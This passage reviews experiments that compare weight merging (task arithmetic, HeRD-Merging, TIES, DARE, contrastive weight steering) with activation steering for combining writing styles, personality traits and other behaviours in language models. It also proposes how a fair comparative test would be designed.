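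$$\Delta W(s) = \sum_k s_k\,\Delta W_k + \sum_{|S| \ge 2} \eta_S \Big(\prod_{t \in S} s_t\Big) R_S$$

$S$ runs over every group of two or more behaviours, $R_S$ is a low-rank matrix trained for that group, and $\eta_S$ is a scale between 0 and 1. When only one behaviour is on, all the products are zero and the method reduces to task arithmetic.

Training $R_S$ requires target next-token probabilities for the combined model. Each token's target is its probability in the original model, multiplied by the factor by which each behaviour alone changes it, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If a token has probability 0.01 in the original model, 0.02 with one behaviour and 0.03 with another, its target with both is 0.06 before rescaling. By this standard, behaviours that affect the same text do not interfere if each changes the relative odds of any two tokens by the same factor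 whether or not other behaviours are active. Weight disentanglement does not provide a workable standard for such behaviours.

A second training stage holds the matrices fixed and sets the scales $\eta_S$. It balances matching the target with keeping the second derivatives small relative to the first, the shifts similar across prompts, and the corrections small.

The corrections have no linear part at zero strength, so HeRD-Merging and task arithmetic give exactly the same vectors $v_k$. To use the corrections, Kunda and colleagues add a steering vector for every group of two or more behaviours, scaled by the product of their strengths. Three behaviours then use seven vectors instead of three, and any improvement in steering must come from the four extra ones. The number of groups grows quickly, reaching 1,013 for ten behaviours.

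### Three writing styles in eight combinations

Kunda and colleagues chose three styles that can occur together: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, overblown language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training conversations in each style, and the team used them to train LoRAs for three models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-4-E2B. Each method then produced 800 texts per model, 100 for each of the eight on-off combinations of the styles.

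A classifier for each style, more than 99.8% accurate on held-out examples, judged whether a text had the style. *Adherence* is the share of texts that show a style when it is on, averaged over the four combinations that include it. All the steering methods acted at a single common layer, which the team selected by how well it separated activations with and without the styles. The figures are averages over the three styles:

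| Steering at one layer | Qwen (%) | Mistral (%) | Gemma (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, HeRD-Merging | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| First-order, task arithmetic | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| RepE | 11.1 | 37.9 | 23.4 | 24.1 |
| ODESteer | 9.0 | 39.2 | 21.3 | 23.2 |
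| RE-Control | 11.3 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 12.9 |

RepE adds a fixed vector, the main direction in which pairs of examples differ. The other three rivals change the activation by an amount that depends on the input. Linear-AcT uses a fitted linear map, while ODESteer and RE-Control take several steps along a gradient.

First-order steering did best in every model, but its lead was large only in Qwen, where it beat the best alternative by 39.3 points. The lead was 3.3 points in Mistral and 0.7 in Gemma, and the Gemma difference is well within the margin of error.

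The formulas for the two first-order methods are identical when only one style is on, so the 3.8-point difference between the methods must come from the other three combinations, where it averages about 5 points. For archaic language in Qwen, adherence rose from 56.2% to 77.8%, which means an average rise of about 29 points in those three combinations. The extra vectors evidently removed much of the interference there, but almost none in Gemma.

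The comparison with other steering methods is less reliable, because Kunda and colleagues took the settings for those methods from the papers that introduced them. Their sample outputs suggest that one setting does not suit all models. When they used contrastive activation addition to elicit archaic language, Qwen still wrote ordinary prose, while Mistral produced "In the quambleence to Indubmandyly". The vector was apparently too weak for Qwen and too strong for Mistral.

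Adherence also doesn't measure text quality. ODESteer had the highest bullet-point score in Mistral, 70.8%, although its sample answer for that style is a meaningless string of strokes and ones. The classifiers were trained on fluent text, so their results on broken text are hard to interpret. Some adherence may also not come from steering. RepE's sample outputs in Qwen look unsteered, yet its bullet-point score was 29.6%, so models may use bullet points in nearly a third of their answers without steering.

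Finally, the averages mix single styles with combinations. Mistral's 16.6% for analogies with HeRD-Merging could mean that the vector works two thirds of the time alone and never alongside another style, which would be evidence of interference. But it could equally mean that the vector works about a sixth of the time with or without other styles, which would not.

### Merged weights against vectors made from them

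Merged weights did far better. HeRD-Merging reached 79.9%, DARE with task arithmetic 78.5%, plain task arithmetic 78.2%, DARE with TIES-Merging 77.8%, KnOTS with TIES-Merging 64.6%, and TIES-Merging alone 60.9%. In Gemma, however, HeRD-Merging scored 68.5%, the same as task arithmetic and below DARE with TIES-Merging at 71.9%.

TIES-Merging scored 17 points higher with DARE than without it, which fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that trimming does less harm after DARE. Here DARE had already dropped 90% of the entries, so trimming to the largest 20% removed nothing more. The merge from TIES-Merging alone may also have been too weak at default settings.

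The gap between 79.9% for merged weights and 46.4% for steering exaggerates the difference between the two approaches, because merging changed every layer and steering only one. A vector for one layer comes from the LoRA updates inside that layer and omits what the LoRAs do elsewhere. Kunda and colleagues also steered at every layer, using vectors from the same LoRAs that they merged. Each cell gives adherence with task arithmetic and then with HeRD-Merging:

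| | Steering, one layer (%) | Steering, all layers (%) | Merged weights, all layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 55.4 / 64.7 | 76.4 / 81.2 | 89.4 / 92.4 |
| Mistral | 40.7 / 42.5 | 32.6 / 35.4 | 76.7 / 78.9 |
| Gemma | 31.8 / 32.0 | 33.7 / 34.3 | 68.5 / 68.5 |

The last two columns are close to a matched comparison because they use the same training data, LoRAs, layers and nominal strengths. Steering every layer closed more than half the gap to merged weights in Qwen, barely helped in Gemma, and made results worse in Mistral.

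One possible reason is how each model's steering vectors spread over its layers. If layer $\ell$ holds a share $p_\ell$ of a behaviour's total squared vector length, the *effective layer count* is

$$P = \frac{1}{\sum_\ell p_\ell^2}$$

which equals $K$ when $K$ layers share the length equally. It averaged 7.4 in Qwen, 11.1 in Mistral and 20.3 in Gemma. This fits the ranking of the models when steering at one layer. But if spread were the main obstacle, steering every layer should have helped Gemma most, and it gained only about two points.

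The styles combined more successfully as merged weights, even allowing for the single styles included in the averages. Task arithmetic averaged 78.2%, so it must have averaged at least 70.9% on the actual combinations, even if every style worked perfectly alone. Steering every layer with the plain sum averaged 47.6%, so it can't have averaged more than 63.4% on the combinations, even if it failed completely on single styles. These figures are for the three models together. For Qwen alone, the same calculation doesn't show which method did better.

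This doesn't show that the steering vectors interfered more with each other, because in two models the analogy vector rarely worked even alone. In Mistral and Gemma, steering every layer produced analogies in only 0.3% of texts, averaged over four combinations of behaviours, while merging by task arithmetic produced them in 77.5% and 62.3%. One of the four combinations was analogies alone, so the vector worked at most 1.2% of the time by itself. It may have failed because an analogy has to suit the question, which may require a shift that depends on the input, although in Qwen fixed vectors at every layer produced analogies in 69.8% of texts.

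### Five personality traits at once

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, compared merging with an activation method on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately for high and low levels of each trait, then merged five task vectors at a time, one per trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low at four strengths. The activation method, NPTI, amplifies or suppresses individual neurons linked to a trait, so it is not a steering vector.

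They measured how well the intended levels correlated with the model's answers in a personality interview and with features of its language:

| | Interview | Language features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| NPTI | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES-Merging with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Merging beat NPTI in the interviews on average, though NPTI did better for openness and agreeableness. On language features, merging clearly beat NPTI only when it used DARE. Prompting did best in the interviews by a wide margin.

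The correlation between the strength of the task vector and the interview score was above 0.9 for single traits but 0.58 for combined traits. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to interference. However, the single vectors had strengths from 0.1 to 2.0 and the combined ones only from 0.1 to 0.4, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference. The combined strengths stopped at 0.4 because larger totals harmed the model's ability to follow instructions.

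Sun and colleagues' ten vectors share something besides the traits. Their cosines were above 0.3, which is very high for vectors over billions of weights, presumably because all ten learned the same conversational format. Subtraction exposed this shared part. Subtracting the vector for a *low* level of a trait should raise the trait, and Sun and colleagues write that it did, but their scores show all five traits falling below the original model's level. On a five-point scale, openness fell from 4.24 to 3.44 and neuroticism from 2.57 to 1.75. The model also began to answer that, as an AI, it has no feelings.

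### Contrastive weight steering

The shared part can be removed before any merging. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, train two LoRAs from the same model, one on examples of a behaviour and one on examples of its opposite, and subtract:

$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_- = \tau_+ - \tau_-$$

Anything both runs learn, such as the format of the answers, largely cancels out, as in contrastive activation addition. Fierro and Roger generated the training examples by instructing a model to show the trait or its opposite while answering simple questions, and left the instruction out during training. They compared the result with *persona vectors*, an activation steering method that also contrasts a trait with its opposite.

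Weight steering usually carried over better to situations unlike the training examples:

- On sycophancy tests far from the training data, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone.
- When the aim was to make the model "evil", activation steering had less effect on direct answers to multiple-choice questions about ethics. When the model reasoned first, activation steering more often left its final answer at odds with its reasoning.
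- In a safety test, the model had learned never to refuse school mathematics problems, and the aim was to make it refuse harmful requests written in the same form. Weight steering worked, while activation steering built from the same refusal examples did not. Simply mixing refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly far.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. Fierro and Roger checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and say a complete picture would need broader tests of ability. They tried only one kind of activation steering and did little to optimise their own method.

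The experiments did not combine vectors for several behaviours. The safety test comes closest, because it adds a refusal vector to the weights of a model already fine-tuned on mathematics. This sums two weight changes, and the refusal vector kept its effect. The test doesn't show how three or four contrastive vectors would behave together.

An informal replication was less favourable to weight steering. A reader commenting on the forum post about weight arithmetic reported scores for how selectively different methods changed a model's regard for authority. Weight steering beat a carefully written prompt and five activation methods but lost to eight others. The reader had applied it more weakly than intended, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

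### Is it the weights or the training?

Contrastive weight steering and first-order steering both start from gradient-based training, while persona vectors and contrastive activation addition only average activations. This difference in training may explain the gap between the two pairs of methods.

The comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which a steering vector trained like the weight changes nearly matched them on tests of traits, avoids this problem. It also covered ten groups of concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is a harmonic mean of how well a text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, so it penalises damage as well as failure:

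| | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Weight change | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Trained vector | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Difference of averages | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The trained vector matched the weight change in Gemma and beat it in Qwen. With an improved objective that also widens the gap between texts with and without the concept, all three trained methods scored 1.62 to 1.65 in Gemma. In Qwen, the vector scored 1.65, the LoRA 1.64 and the weight change 1.43. So for a single concept, a fixed vector loses little or no performance if it is trained the same way. Xu and colleagues steered one concept at a time, so their result doesn't show whether vectors or weight changes combine better.

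Two studies of protein models, which generate sequences of amino acids instead of words, add some evidence from outside language. *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) steered for heat resistance and solubility together, with the heat-resistance vector at half strength:

$$v = 0.5\,v_{\text{heat}} + v_{\text{sol}}$$

The sum of the steering vectors did better than fine-tuning on both properties in two models, without making the proteins less diverse or novel. The gains were smaller than when steering for one property at a time, but halving one of the vectors would reduce its effect even without interference. The comparison was also with ordinary fine-tuning, not with a merge of two fine-tuned models.

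*Where to Edit?* compared subtracting task vectors with editing the features of a sparse autoencoder, on six properties such as electric charge and molecular weight. Task vectors controlled some properties better and feature editing controlled others better, and which method worked better for each property was somewhat consistent across three models. If the same is true of language, the better choice may depend on the behaviour, and developers might want to use both. So far the gains from training both together, as Adila and colleagues did, have been small.

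### What a fair test would hold equal

No published experiment combines several behaviours in both weights and activations while holding everything else equal. The most useful such experiment would compare four methods at one layer: a merge of LoRAs, first-order vectors from those LoRAs, vectors trained directly, and differences of average activations. All four would use the same examples, and the three trained methods would use the same objective. Comparing the directly trained vectors with the differences of average activations would then show how much training helps. Comparing the merged LoRAs with the directly trained vectors would show how much it helps to let the shift depend on the input.

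Using the same layer for every vector may put some at a disadvantage, since Kang and colleagues' language vectors worked best at earlier layers than their behaviour vectors. A LoRA trained on every layer doesn't have this problem. The test should therefore have a second round where each method can use the layers that work best for it.

The experimenter could equalise strength by adjusting each behaviour, on separate prompts, until it succeeds equally often alone, say in 80% of texts. Using the same length or multiplier would not make the strengths equal. If a behaviour then succeeded less often in combination, the drop would be interference. Some methods will not reach 80% without ruining the text. That is a failure of the single vector, so it should be reported in a separate column.

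The loss of general ability also has to be equal. A simple rule would be to set the same maximum loss for every combination, both in coherence and on a test of unrelated skills such as mathematics, and compare how much of each behaviour the combinations achieve within that limit.

Evaluations should report results for every combination separately, including those in which a behaviour is *off*. A method that turned every answer into bullet points would score 100% on adherence for that style, even though using bullet points when the style is off is also interference. The samples also need to be larger. With 100 texts per combination, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and halving that margin takes 400 texts.

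Part of this needs no new training, because Kunda and colleagues have released their code, data and fine-tuned models, and their design already covers all eight combinations. Scoring each combination separately would show how often each style still appears when combined with others, and how often it appears when it shouldn't.
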